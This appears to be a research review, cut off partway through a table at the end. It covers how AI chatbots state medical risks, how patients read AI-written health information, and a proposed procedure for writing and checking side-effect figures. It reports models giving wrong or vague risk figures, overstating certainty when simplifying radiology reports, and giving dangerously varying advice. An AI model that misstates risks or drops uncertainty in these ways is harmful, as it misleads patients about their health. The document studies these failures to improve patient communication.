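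These probabilities always fell between 32% and 34%, although 43% of the patients had sepsis and only 11% had heart failure. They were no better than chance at separating patients who had a condition from those who did not. Asking the models to state a percentage worked no better. For heart failure, the percentages stated by the larger model, Llama 3 70B, missed the actual rate by 77 percentage points on average, but by only 1 point when the prompt also gave the patient's sex. A risk estimate that changes this much with one added detail is not usable. A conventional statistical program trained on the same patients did better throughout.

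Newer models may state better percentages, but a token probability will still describe text rather than patients. It can, however, help separate a model's correct answers from its incorrect ones. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 2,522 multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam. In random pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model, the correct answer had the higher token probability 71% to 87% of the time, depending on the model. It had the higher stated confidence only about 50% to 70% of the time, which is barely better than chance for the weakest models.

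A developer might therefore use token probabilities to flag answers for checking. However, a risk statement spans many tokens, unlike an exam answer that is a single letter.

### Is a wrong number worse than a vague word?

Given these errors, a developer might prefer a chatbot to write "uncommon" rather than risk a wrong figure. A number looks more exact than a vague word, and a patient may remember it, repeat it to her family and base a decision on it. HealthDay quotes Michael Foote, a New York cancer specialist who has seen patients arrive in tears because a chatbot told them they had six to 12 months to live. He called the figure "totally ridiculous".

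Patients who are given only a word such as "common" will turn it into a number, and neither the developer nor the chatbot controls which one. In the statin trial that Yang and colleagues review, patients' average estimate of the risk was 34% after reading "common" and 8% after reading the correct figure, 2.5%. If readers inflate a wrong figure by the same factor as a correct one, a chatbot would have to write about 10%, four times the true risk, to mislead them as much as "common" did. To mislead them as much as "rare" did, the figure would have to be nearly nine times the true risk.

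This reply applies only to figures that are too high. If a chatbot writes 0.1% for a dangerous side effect that occurs in 5% of users, the patient may ignore early symptoms, when the word "common" would have kept her alert. Figures that are too low are therefore a better reason to worry about false precision than figures that are too high, especially for serious harms.

Words can also understate a risk. *Large language models and artificial intelligence*, a review of research on clinic letters, describes a study in which ChatGPT called every surgical complication "rare", including wound infection, which follows 16% of breast reductions. Readers usually overestimate "rare", taking it to mean about 10%, but even that would be below the true risk of infection.

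A wrong number is also easier to catch than a misleading word like "uncommon". A developer can automatically compare "3 in 100" with a drug's label, and a patient can ask her pharmacist whether it is right. They would have to decide what "uncommon" means before they could check it the same way.

The objection is most convincing when a chatbot has no source and would have to produce a figure from memory. But a word such as "rare" is no more reliable if it also comes from memory, so the chatbot should say that it has no reliable figure. By that standard, ChatGPT-3.5's 16 missing answers in the test by Zhu and colleagues were preferable to wrong ones. They were still a poor result for the person asking, because the researchers had found a published figure for every question.

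## How do people read medical explanations written by AI?

A patient can like and trust a chatbot's answer about a side effect and still misjudge how likely the side effect is. Ratings of liking and trust are easy to collect, but they are weak evidence that readers understood an answer or will act sensibly on it. Researchers have to test for those things by giving readers a quiz or a decision to make.

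Many studies of AI-written health information involve no patients. *Generative AI/LLMs for Plain Language Medical Information* (Pal, Wangmo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 44 studies published between January 2023 and July 2024, and only three included patients. In most of the others, health professionals judged the answers instead.

### Patients often prefer the chatbot's answer

For *Patients prefer ChatGPT to institutional websites for questions on radiation-based imaging exams* (2026), Jankowski, Mourad and colleagues recruited 328 people in radiology waiting rooms in Switzerland, the United States and Lebanon. Each patient read one of five common questions about radiation from medical imaging and two answers to it, one from an official or professional website and one from ChatGPT-3.5. That model was already old when the study began in December 2024. Patients rated both answers from 1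 to 7 without knowing which was which.

On average, ChatGPT's answers scored 0.70 points higher than the website's for satisfaction, 0.65 for trust, 0.51 for reassurance and 0.27 for how understandable they were. The table shows the average ratings for each question, with the website's rating first.

| Question | Satisfaction | Trust | Reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can radiation from X-ray-guided procedures do? | 4.7 / 5.6 | 4.8 / 5.3 | 4.2 / 4.7 |
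| Have I had too many scans? | 5.5 / 5.6 | 5.1 / 5.4 | 5.6 / 5.3 |
| How long should I wait to get pregnant after an X-ray? | 4.8 / 5.6 | 4.2 / 5.4 | 4.5 / 5.1 |
| Must I stop breastfeeding after a scan with iodine contrast? | 4.7 / 5.9 | 4.2 / 5.3 | 4.5 / 5.5 |
| How can radiation treat cancer if it is harmful? | 4.5 / 5.8 | 4.4 / 5.2 | 4.3 / 5.4 |

For the question about X-ray-guided procedures, the website gave the risk of skin injury as 1 in 10,000. ChatGPT listed six possible harms, including burns, cataracts and infertility, but gave no figures, using phrases such as "in some cases" and "in rare cases" instead. Patients were more satisfied with ChatGPT's answer and trusted it more.

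The raters evidently approved of ChatGPT's answer even though it left out the figure. This doesn't show that they prefer words to numbers, because the answer was also several times longer and covered more harms. But a developer who relied on such ratings to improve a chatbot would have little reason to add numbers.

Patients also preferred ChatGPT's answer when it conflicted with official advice. On breastfeeding, the website cited American guidelines under which the contrast agent is considered safe for mother and baby, while ChatGPT wrote that mothers should typically stop breastfeeding for a short time. On pregnancy, the website told couples they don't need to wait to conceive after a diagnostic X-ray, because the doses are too small to matter. ChatGPT advised them to consult a professional and mentioned waiting periods of one to three months after "significant radiation doses". Patients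 had no way to check either answer, but in both cases they trusted ChatGPT more, by more than one point, and even found its answers more reassuring.

Length and detail probably explain part of the preference. In their comments, patients called the websites' answers superficial 57 times, but called ChatGPT's too long only 16 times. ChatGPT had its largest lead in satisfaction on the cancer question, where its answer was nine times as long as the website's. It had almost no lead on the question about too many scans, where the website's answer was also long and addressed the patient's situation. Jankowski and colleagues suspect that a warm tone helped too, but they did not vary tone and length separately.

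The order of the answers may have influenced the ratings, because most patients used paper forms with a fixed order. The website's answer came first for three questions and ChatGPT's for the other two. ChatGPT's answers did better whichever came first, so order can't explain the whole preference.

### Readers trust inaccurate answers too

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can tell good AI answers from bad ones. The researchers took 150 patient questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public, and had GPT-3, an older model, answer them too. Four physicians judged the AI answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy.

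In one experiment, 98 online participants guessed whether each answer came from a doctor or an AI. They were right about half the time, no better than chance, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. In another experiment, 96 participants rated the answers without knowing the source.

| Answer | Judged valid | Trust (1–5) | Would follow the advice (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
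| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

Most worryingly, participants judged 87% of the low-accuracy AI answers valid and were almost as willing to follow them as the accurate ones. However, an answer was classed as low-accuracy even if three of the four physicians marked it "maybe" accurate and the fourth marked it accurate. Some of the trust that Shekar and colleagues describe as excessive may therefore have gone to answers that were incomplete rather than wrong.

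The comparison with doctors is less telling. Their answers were often hurried forum posts with typing errors, and participants found them harder to understand.

One pair of answers shows how a vague word can sound acceptable. A patient asked whether an operation to reduce the size of the lungs would cure air trapped under the skin. The doctor began with "No" and explained that the operation treats a different problem. GPT-3 answered that it was "possible" the operation would help, though not guaranteed. On average, patients take "possible" to mean a probability of about 43%, so a reader could conclude that the operation had a fair chance of working.

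Readers in these comparisons did not know who had written the answers, but people who use a chatbot do. In a third experiment, Shekar and colleagues told participants, at random, that the answers came from a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by an AI. Participants trusted accurate AI answers more when told that a doctor had written them, but the label made no clear difference for inaccurate ones. Blind comparisons may therefore somewhat overstate how much patients trust a chatbot.

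### Feeling informed and being informed

Radiology reports, which describe what a scan shows, have become the main test of whether AI can make medical text understandable. Radiologists write them for other doctors, but many patients can now read them online as soon as they are ready. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) combined 38 studies in which language models, mostly versions of GPT, rewrote these reports in plain language.

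Lay readers rated their understanding of the reports on a scale from 1 to 5. In the ten studies where the same people rated both versions, the simplified reports scored 2.00 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.54 to 2.46), which is half the scale's range. Alabed and colleagues warn that readers' ratings of their own understanding don't always match what they actually understood, and call for tests with questions about the content.

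In *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports*, Alarifi, Luo and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 803 people recruited online to read either a real brain scan report or a version simplified by ChatGPT 5.2, then gave them a seven-point quiz. Readers of the simplified version scored 5.78 on average, compared with 5.61 for readers of the original. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.007) but tiny, equal to about one more correct answer for every six readers.

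The two results can't be compared directly because they come from different reports, readers and scales. But one is half of its scale and the other is about a fortieth, which suggests that ratings can greatly exaggerate how much people learn from a simplified text.

Alarifi and colleagues' trial may also have understated the benefit. Readers of the original report already got about 80% of the quiz right, which left little room for improvement. More than four in five had a university degree. Each earned only 25 cents, so some may have answered without reading carefully. A patient with less education who reads her own report might gain more.

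Simplifying the report did not affect anxiety, which averaged 3.24 out of 5 for the simplified version and 3.23 for the original. However, people who scored higher on the quiz tended to be slightly more anxious (a correlation of 0.18). Alarifi and colleagues call this a "paradox of clarity" and suggest that understanding a report makes patients worry. Their experiment gives little support for this, because the group with the simplified report understood slightly more but was about as anxious as the other group. The gain in understanding was so small, though, that any effect on anxiety would have been hard to detect. The correlation may instead exist because people who skimmed the report both scored lower and worried less.

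Other studies that rely on ratings have the same weakness. In *Evaluation of ChatGPT-Generated Simplifications of Shoulder MRI Reports*, volunteers found simplified reports useful but were less positive about how well they understood the medical terms and the shoulder problem. The researchers concluded that the ratings "do not demonstrate improved patient comprehension".

Researchers also judge simplified texts with readability formulas, which mostly measure the length of words and sentences. In the studies that Alabed and colleagues combined, simplifying CT reports lowered the reading level from about the 13th US school grade to the 7th. These formulas can't detect a misleading risk word, so "This side effect is rare" would score very well even if patients badly misjudged how often the side effect occurs.

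### What happens to "possible" when AI simplifies a text

A radiologist who is unsure what a scan shows will write that a finding is "possibly" or "likely" a certain disease, or list several diseases that could explain it. If a model drops such words, the text becomes easier to read but conveys more certainty than the radiologist had.

In an early study, *ChatGPT makes medicine easy to swallow*, medical professionals checked 45 reports that ChatGPT had simplified. One original report listed glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, after the abbreviation "DD", for differential diagnosis, meaning a condition that might explain the finding. ChatGPT's version said that the mass was a glioblastoma, so a patient would have read a suspicion as a diagnosis.

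ChatGPT also replaced a number with a word. The radiologist had measured a growing mass at up to 22 millimetres, and ChatGPT called it a "small, abnormal growth". The reader lost a figure that she could have looked up or shown to her doctor, as with the percentages that ChatGPT dropped in Ahamed and colleagues' test.

These examples don't show how often newer models make such changes. The professionals found incorrect passages in 51% of those early reports. Alabed and colleagues put the rate at 7.2% across 13 studies, and the rate of clinically significant errors at 0.9% across only two. These rates may leave out cases where a word like "possibly" was dropped, because someone checking for false statements might not count a missing hedge as an error. *Perceived communication quality of a standardized neuroradiology report following AI-based simplification*, a 2026 study, still lists poorly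 conveyed uncertainty among the dangers of simplified reports.

Alarifi and colleagues did not analyse whether ChatGPT 5.2 had kept the radiologist's expressions of uncertainty. A quiz could test this by asking readers what each finding was and how sure the radiologist was of it.

### Do chatbots help people make better decisions?

The best-known test of how chatbots affect people's medical decisions is a randomised trial at the University of Oxford. The researchers' press release, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026), reports that 1,298 British adults read medical scenarios written by doctors, including one about a young man who gets a severe headache after a night out. They had to identify the likely condition and choose what to do, for example see a family doctor or go to hospital. Some used a chatbot, while a control group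 used any other method they liked, such as a web search.

Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* gives the main results. The chatbots used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which were among the best models in late 2024, but newer models have since replaced them.

| | Identified the condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 95% | about 56% |
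| People using the models | under 35% | about 44% |

People in the control group who used search engines identified the condition more than 40% of the time, more often than people who used chatbots did. Chatbot users were no better than the control group at choosing what to do.

Adam Mahdi, the senior researcher, told Science News that "AI has the medical knowledge, but people struggle to get useful advice from it". This fits the results for identifying the condition, where accuracy fell by about 60 percentage points when people used the models. It fits the choice of action less well, because even with the full scenario the models recommended the right action only slightly more than half the time. Accuracy fell by another 12 points when people used them. The models' own advice was therefore a large part of the problem in choosing an action, and a patient's safety depends more on going to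 hospital in time than on knowing the name of her condition.

Bean and colleagues found that conversations failed in several ways. People often didn't know what information the model needed, and gave it in small pieces. The models' answers changed a lot with small changes in wording. The models also mixed good and bad suggestions, and users had trouble telling them apart. Some users ignored a correct diagnosis.

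Two participants given the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, received different advice from GPT-4o when they worded their symptoms differently. Both mentioned a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that the "worst headache ever" had come on suddenly, and received advice to get immediate help. The other wrote "terrible headache", and received a reply suggesting that it might be a migraine and advising rest in a dark room. In a real case, following that advice could have been fatal.

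The trial did not test risk figures, but the same problem could affect them. The risk of a side effect depends on details such as age, dose and other illnesses, and a patient who doesn't know that these matter may not mention them. A chatbot could then give a figure that is accurate for a group the patient doesn't belong to.

It is unclear how well the results apply to current chatbots and real patients. Newer models may ask better questions and give better advice on when to seek help. More medical knowledge alone would not have changed much, since the models in the trial already identified 95% of the conditions when they had all the facts. Real patients know their own symptoms and have more reason to be careful than volunteers acting out a scenario, but they have no doctor's summary to copy from.

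### Longer and more confident answers

Readers who can't judge an answer by its content may judge it by how it sounds. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this with 301 people in the United States. Participants read answers that GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or a version of GPT-4o gave to exam or trivia questions, and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct.

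Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Given a random pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, they would have been more confident in the correct one about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities would have been higher for the correct answer 75% to 78% of the time, so they contained useful information about reliability that the explanations didn't convey.

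The researchers then varied the explanations. Long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, short ones had 24 to 34 words, and others gave the answer without reasons. Each began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", or a close equivalent.

Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at telling whether it was right. This may help explain why patients trusted ChatGPT's long answers about radiation more than the websites' short ones. A chatbot that adds three paragraphs of background to a doubtful side-effect rate may make the rate more convincing without giving the patient any more reason to believe it.

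Expressions of confidence also strongly affected how much people trusted an answer. Trust was lowest when the answer began with "I am not sure" and highest when it began with "I am sure". Such wording is useful only if it matches how reliable the answer is. To estimate the benefit, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings in which the model's wording happened to match its internal probability. Participants were clearly better at telling right answers from wrong ones in these cases, although still not as good as the models.

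However, matching the wording did not help participants answer the exam questions correctly themselves. They mostly lacked the knowledge to correct a wrong answer, and when they overruled the model, they were right only 33% of the time. Similarly, a patient who reads "I am not sure of this figure" won't learn the correct risk from it, but unlike the participants, she can ask a pharmacist.

The questions were not from patients, so these effects may be larger or smaller for medical advice. Someone worried about a drug might react more strongly to "I am not sure" than someone answering a trivia question, and might also mistake uncertainty about a figure for uncertainty about whether the drug is safe.

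### Do warnings and lessons help?

Zhou and colleagues compared the usual footer, "AI can make mistakes", with much fuller warnings in an experiment with 500 US adults. The 116 people in the comparison group saw only the footer. The other 384 read a series of cards, each describing a risk of language models and giving an example of a bad health answer. They had to wait five seconds on each card and rate how important it was. Everyone then looked at the same five conversations between a user and ChatGPT about health topics such as diabetes and loneliness.

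The cards lowered trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale. This is a difference of 0.45 standard deviations, usually considered a small to medium effect. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about risks in general. Adding an explanation of how language models produce errors had no clear further effect (p = 0.071).

People who saw the cards did not feel surer about when to rely on AI, although the researchers had expected them to. Their confidence averaged 3.85, compared with 3.97 in the comparison group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who knew more about AI did feel more confident after seeing the cards, while people who don't enjoy analytical thinking felt less confident. High confidence is not always good, since among those who saw only the footer, the people who understood AI least were the most confident.

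Zhou and colleagues measured general trust, so the results don't show whether the cards helped people spot a bad answer. Someone who trusts every answer a little less will doubt a correct side-effect rate as much as an invented one. The cards made people less inclined to prefer AI to a web search for medical questions, but a web search may also give vague or outdated figures.

More specific teaching seems to have more specific effects. *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically* (Ayre, Taba and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 592 Australians who had used ChatGPT but had no university degree. One group saw a short animation about asking ChatGPT health questions, and another saw a set of images on the same topic. A control group rated their intentions without having seen either.

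| Average intention to ask ChatGPT (1–5) | Animation | Images | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk questions | 2.42 | 2.69 | 3.12 |
| Lower-risk questions | 3.94 | 3.90 | 3.89 |

The higher-risk questions were requests for advice about a specific treatment, the meaning of a blood test result, or whether to see a doctor about symptoms. The lower-risk ones were requests for general information, such as what a blood test measures. People who had seen the materials became more cautious about asking the higher-risk questions but no less willing to ask the lower-risk ones. This is closer to good judgement than to a general loss of trust, though trust in ChatGPT also fell.

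The participants stated their intentions immediately after a lesson about which questions are risky, so they may partly have been repeating what they had just learned. Ayre and colleagues also acknowledge that intentions often don't turn into behaviour.

The lesson might also do little for someone who asks how often a drug causes a rash. Participants were still happy to ask ChatGPT for general information about treatments, and this question sounds like a request for that. But the answer could contain an invented figure or a word such as "common", and neither the animation nor Zhou and colleagues' cards would explain what the word means.

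### How large would an AI-written risk seem?

None of these studies tested how the format of an AI's answer affects people's estimates of a medical risk. The closest evidence comes from the leaflet experiments, in which patients who read "common" gave much higher estimates than those who read the number. There is no obvious reason why people would interpret the word differently in a chat window, particularly as they often can't tell AI-written text from a doctor's. A chatbot that writes "common" for 2.5% will therefore probably mislead patients about as much as a leaflet does.

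The effect of a whole answer is harder to predict, because a chatbot surrounds the word or number with much more text than a leaflet does. Some of that text may make a risk seem smaller. For example, ChatGPT's answer about X-ray-guided procedures included a reassurance that the benefits typically outweigh the risks. But it also listed harms that the website had not mentioned, and one patient commented that such an answer left people better informed but more anxious. Patients may also believe a figure more readily, correct or not, when it comes with a long explanation.

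Jankowski and colleagues had every patient read two answers, one with "1 in 10 000" and one with only words. The researchers could have used the same answers to test directly how each format affects patients' understanding of the risk, but they would have had to give each patient only one answer and then ask how many of 10,000 patients would have a skin injury.

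## How should an assistant write and check a risk statement?

Suppose a patient asks a chatbot whether her new blood-pressure tablet causes constipation, and the chatbot drafts the answer "Constipation is a common side effect". In trials of this invented drug, 25 of 1,000 users got constipation within 12 weeks, as did 10 of 1,000 people on a placebo. The draft uses "common" as European regulators do, but most patients would think it means a far higher risk than 2.5%. The seven steps below turn the draft into a usable statement, though some steps have much better support than others.

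| Step | In the example | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the outcome and the patient's group | Constipation in adults on the standard dose for 12 weeks | Direct evidence that people misread risks with no reference class |
| 2. Retrieve the figure from a label, trial or review | 25 of 1,000 on the drug, 10 of 1,000 on placebo | Direct evidence, mainly from one small test of disease statistics |
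| 3. Do the conversions with code | 25 − 10 = 15 and 1,000 − 25 = 975 | Judgement |
| 4. State the baseline and the extra risk over one denominator | 10 in 1,000 without the drug, 15 more with it | Direct evidence |
| 5. Give both those affected and those not | 25 get constipation, 975 do not | Inference from mixed studies of framing |
| 6. Add severity and what to do | Usually mild; when to call a doctor | Inference, partly from research on heart disease |
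| 7. Cite the source | The drug's label, with its date | Judgement |

In the first step, the assistant may have to ask the patient for details such as her dose. It should ask only for details that would change the figure, because a patient faced with a long list of questions may give up.

The best source is usually one that reports both groups, such as the table of trial results in a US label. If the assistant starts from a European package leaflet, it should look for the exact figure in the summary for doctors or in a published trial.

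Although current models can subtract 10 from 25 without help, a few lines of code are safer because they give the same result every time and leave a record that a developer can check.

For the fourth step, Trevena and colleagues report that stating the extra risk after the baseline may work best with a graphic. They also see no advantage in giving the same risk as both a frequency and a percentage, so the assistant can leave out "2.5%".

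Official advice on format does not always match the research. The NHS content guide, for example, prefers "1 in 7 people" to "14.3% of people". This format is easy to read for a single risk, but in the constipation example it would give 1 in 40 users, 1 in 100 people on placebo and 1 extra case in 67, and few patients could see how the three are related.

For the fifth step, the UK's Patient Information Forum (PIF) suggests that writers consider giving the number of people who avoid a side effect beside the number who get it, which guards against one-sided framing.

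The sixth step reflects what patients ask for. Nguyen describes an international survey of 332 women who had osteoporosis or were at risk of a fracture. Almost all thought it important to discuss the consequences of a fracture as well as its likelihood. He also cites evidence from heart medicine that people respond better to a risk when they learn what they can do about it. Neither finding concerns constipation, but a patient who knows only that 25 in 1,000 people get it can't tell when to call a doctor.

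### The full statement and the short one

With some further invented details, the seven steps give this answer:

"Of 1,000 adults who take this drug for 12 weeks, about 25 get constipation and 975 do not. Of 1,000 similar adults who take a dummy pill, about 10 get constipation, so the drug causes about 15 extra cases. The constipation is usually mild and often improves with more fluids and fibre. Call your doctor or pharmacist if it lasts more than a week. Get urgent help if you also have severe stomach pain or are vomiting. These figures come from the trials in section 6 of the drug's US label, dated March 2026."

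Some patients will want only the gist: "Most people who take this drug don't get constipation. About 25 in 1,000 do, and 10 of them would probably have had it anyway. It is usually mild, but get urgent help if you have severe stomach pain or are vomiting."

The assistant could give the short version first and offer the rest. *A cross-sectional evaluation of large language model chatbot interfaces*, a study of chatbots' answers about shingles, similarly suggests starting with a concise explanation and the key safety actions, then giving the details and sources. The short version should therefore include the warning about stomach pain, even though it makes up nearly a third of the text.

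### When the figure is missing or doesn't fit

If the assistant can find only the word "common" in a European leaflet, it can write, "The leaflet puts this at between 10 and 100 in every 1,000 users, and I couldn't find a more exact figure." It should not pick the middle of the band, 55 in 1,000, which would be more than twice the true risk in the example. It also can't work out how many extra cases the drug causes, because the band doesn't show how many people would get constipation without it. Using 1,000 as the denominator for both limits may avoid the confusion that ranges caused in user tests of leaflets, but this is an inference.

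If there is no reliable figure, the assistant should say so: "Some people have reported constipation while taking this drug, but I couldn't find a reliable figure for how often it happens." It can still describe the symptom and explain when to get help.

A risk figure is harder to apply when it comes from a different group. Suppose a patient is 82, and the trials, which included nobody over 65, found that 25 in 1,000 people got constipation over 12 weeks with the drug and 10 in 1,000 without it. Among people her age, 50 in 1,000 get constipation over 12 weeks without the drug. If the drug adds the same number of cases at every age, her risk with it is 50 + 15 = 65 in 1,000. If it multiplies the risk by the same factor, 25 ÷ 10 = 2.5, her risk is 125 in 1,000, with 75 extra cases instead of 15. The trials can't show which calculation is right for her.

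An assistant that picks one of these results without saying so presents an assumption as a measurement. It is safer to give the trial figures, say that they come from people under 65, and add that constipation is more common at her age even without the drug. If there is a reliable study of older patients, the assistant should use that instead. This advice is a judgement, since a patient may find one adjusted number easier to use.

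### How to word uncertain evidence

Even the original figures are uncertain. With 1,000 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval is about 4 to 26 extra cases per 1,000. The assistant could give this range, describe the uncertainty in words, or leave it out.

*Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding* (Holst, Woloshin and colleagues, 2025) compared these options in parallel randomised trials in the United States and Norway. Participants read a summary of a real study on whether wearing glasses lowers the chance of catching COVID-19. One version described the certainty of the evidence in plain language. Another used the standard wording of GRADE, a widely used system for rating medical evidence, and a third did not describe the certainty. Half the summaries also gave a margin of error.

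The researchers analysed answers from 543 Americans and 452 Norwegians. Based on the evidence, a reader should have answered "mixed but more unsure than sure" about the benefit. The table shows how many people chose that answer when there was no margin of error.

| Description of certainty | United States | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 42% |
| GRADE wording | 33% | 42% |
| Plain language | 37% | 53% |

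Across both trials, the odds of a correct answer were 1.82 times as high with plain language as with no description (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 2.88). The result for the GRADE wording was inconclusive.

Adding a margin of error to plain language undid much of this benefit. Only 28% of Americans and 37% of Norwegians answered correctly, because more people became "very unsure". That mistake is fairly harmless when the evidence is weak. A bigger concern is that 73% of the people who saw a margin of error could not pick the statement that matched it.

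These results favour a plain sentence in the constipation answer, such as "The trials make it fairly clear that the drug causes some extra cases, but less clear how many." The assistant can keep the range of 4 to 26 for patients who ask. This is an inference, because plain language in the trials helped with how sure people were that glasses work, but neither wording helped them understand the uncertainty about harms.

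### Frightened patients, and patients who want no numbers

A long list of side effects can do harm by itself. *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* describes a patient who asks a chatbot for the side effects of a new antidepressant and gets a list that doesn't make clear how common or severe each one is. She might become so anxious that she never starts the drug.

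When a patient sounds frightened, the assistant should first check whether she has symptoms that need urgent care. It can then start with the reassuring facts: "Most people who take this drug don't get constipation, and when it happens it is usually mild." It should then give the same figures it would give a calm patient. The chatbots that Jackson and colleagues tested often left out numbers when the question sounded anxious. The advice to change the order and tone but not the figures is a judgement, since the study did not measure how patients reacted.

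If a patient asks for no numbers, the assistant should describe the risk in words, for example, "Most people who take this drug don't get constipation. A few do, and some of them would have had it anyway." "Most" and "a few" are vague, but they are harder to misread badly than "common". The assistant can add that figures are available. It should make this offer more prominent for a serious harm, because someone who doesn't want numbers about constipation may want them about a stroke.

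### Where to build in the procedure

Developers can try to improve risk statements through the patient's prompt, the system prompt, the sources the chatbot searches, a fixed template or the model's training. Tests of these approaches used different questions and scores, so they don't allow a fair ranking of them.

Changing what patients type seems to help least. The OARS reminder, for example, improved answers only slightly. *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt* (Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn, 2026) illustrates a more active approach, in which a model helps a patient add information that matters for safety to her question. In the paper's example, a 23-year-old woman asks about retinoids for acne. Whether she might become pregnant matters because some retinoids cause severe birth defects.

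A system prompt applies to every patient's conversation. It can make a model give a number, but the number may still be wrong, as happened with "rare" in Jackson and colleagues' second experiment. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer’s disease*, a 2026 review, also found that better prompts made answers more relevant and easier to act on, but not more accurate. Rebitschek and colleagues add that relying entirely on a hidden prompt may make patients less involved in their own decisions.

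Retrieval gives the model facts to work with. In the Alzheimer's review, a chatbot that retrieved information from a set of documents scored 83.8 for usability, compared with 72.5 for ordinary ChatGPT, but was no more accurate. Accuracy in these studies was generally high even without retrieval, which left little room for improvement.

Retrieval doesn't prevent every error either. *Evaluating a Chatbot as a Companion for Patients With Breast Cancer* tested a chatbot that searched guidelines and patient leaflets. Of its answers to 104 questions from German patients, researchers found 20 incomplete and 6 potentially harmful. Results were better in *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots*, a 2026 rheumatology study, where most of the evaluated answers seemed safe and correct. But a language model made that assessment, and both studies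 rated whole answers rather than risk figures.

A fixed template gives the developer the most control. It might read, "Of [number] people who take [drug] for [period], [number] get [outcome] and [number] do not." A program fills the gaps from a database, and the model writes only the surrounding text. The evidence for this approach is indirect. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues found that including the exact risk in the prompt did not improve models' choice of risk words, so it makes sense to print the figure instead of asking the model to describe it.

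Letting a model write everything is riskier than using a template. In *An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis*, rheumatologists rated a model's decision aids 1.7 for factual consistency, on a scale where 1 is unacceptable and 2 is acceptable. A template would prevent such errors only in the sentences it produces, and any mistake in the database would reach every patient who asked.

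Training could improve the whole answer. In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) condensed thousands of criteria that doctors had written for individual questions into 29 general principles, such as staying faithful to the available evidence. During training, another model rewarded answers that followed the principles. Models trained this way did about as well as models trained on the doctors' original criteria, at a much lower cost. Putting the principles into prompts also improved answers, without any training.

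The principles came from tasks such as summarising patient data, so the result doesn't show that models learned to state the risk of a side effect. A developer could add a principle such as "gives both risks over the same denominator". The system would then have to recognise when that principle applies, because irrelevant principles made the training signal worse.

For the constipation answer, the most promising approach combines retrieval, code and a template, with a system prompt that specifies when the model should use them. Each number then comes from a source outside the model. Training could help with what a template can't cover, such as noticing that a patient is frightened.

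### What developers publish

In its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) recommends expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions. In a Japanese announcement, *ChatGPT の健康分野における能力向上* (2026), the company reports that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week, and that GPT-5.5 Instant has become better at explaining uncertainty and asking for relevant background. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*, hundreds of doctors in 60 countries help OpenAI assess qualities such as accuracy, safety, communication and completeness.

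Microsoft puts more emphasis on sources. Its *Introducing Copilot Health* describes answers that draw on health organisations in 50 countries, link to the sources and include answer cards written by experts. The cards resemble a fixed template, and the links would cover the seventh step.

These aims are sensible but too general to settle how a chatbot should describe a 2.5% risk. For example, "Constipation is a common side effect", with a link to the leaflet, is accurate by the official definition and cites a good source. A published rule such as "give the number of people affected, with and without the drug" would be more useful, because outsiders could check whether a chatbot follows it.

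### What HealthBench measures

HealthBench is OpenAI's test of how well models answer health questions. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a similar Chinese test, reports that 262 doctors wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, and that GPT-4.1 judges whether an answer meets them. According to *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and an answer's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the most it could have earned. Negative totals count as zero.

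A model's total score doesn't show how well it states risks. Suppose the constipation question had three criteria: 5 points for mentioning constipation, 5 for explaining when to get help and 3 for giving the absolute risk. An answer that calls constipation "common" and explains when to call a doctor would earn 10 of 13 points, or 77%, without giving any figures. With different criteria, the same answer could score much higher or lower.

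Two of HealthBench's seven themes cover related skills, responding under uncertainty and adapting an answer to the user's expertise. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which used HealthBench questions to test Google's AI summaries, assigned 1,612 questions to these two themes. But uncertainty in HealthBench is often about what is wrong with the patient. In an example from Ravichandran and colleagues, a user demands the cause of a headache without giving any details, and the answer earns points for declining to name a cause and recommending a professional.

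Ravichandran and colleagues work for Synduct, whose medical assistant searches the literature before it answers. The assistant scored 0.68 on the 1,000 hardest conversations, compared with 0.46 for GPT-5. Its lowest score, 0.58, was for completeness. Leaving out a baseline risk would lower that score if a doctor had written a criterion for it. Developers could get a more useful measure by selecting the questions about how likely something is and separately reporting scores for the criteria about numbers.

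### Automatic checks

A program can check much of a risk statement. A developer would first collect several hundred questions about side effects, benefits and test results, and record the correct figures, patient group, time period and source for each. The table shows how the checks would work for constipation.

| Check | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
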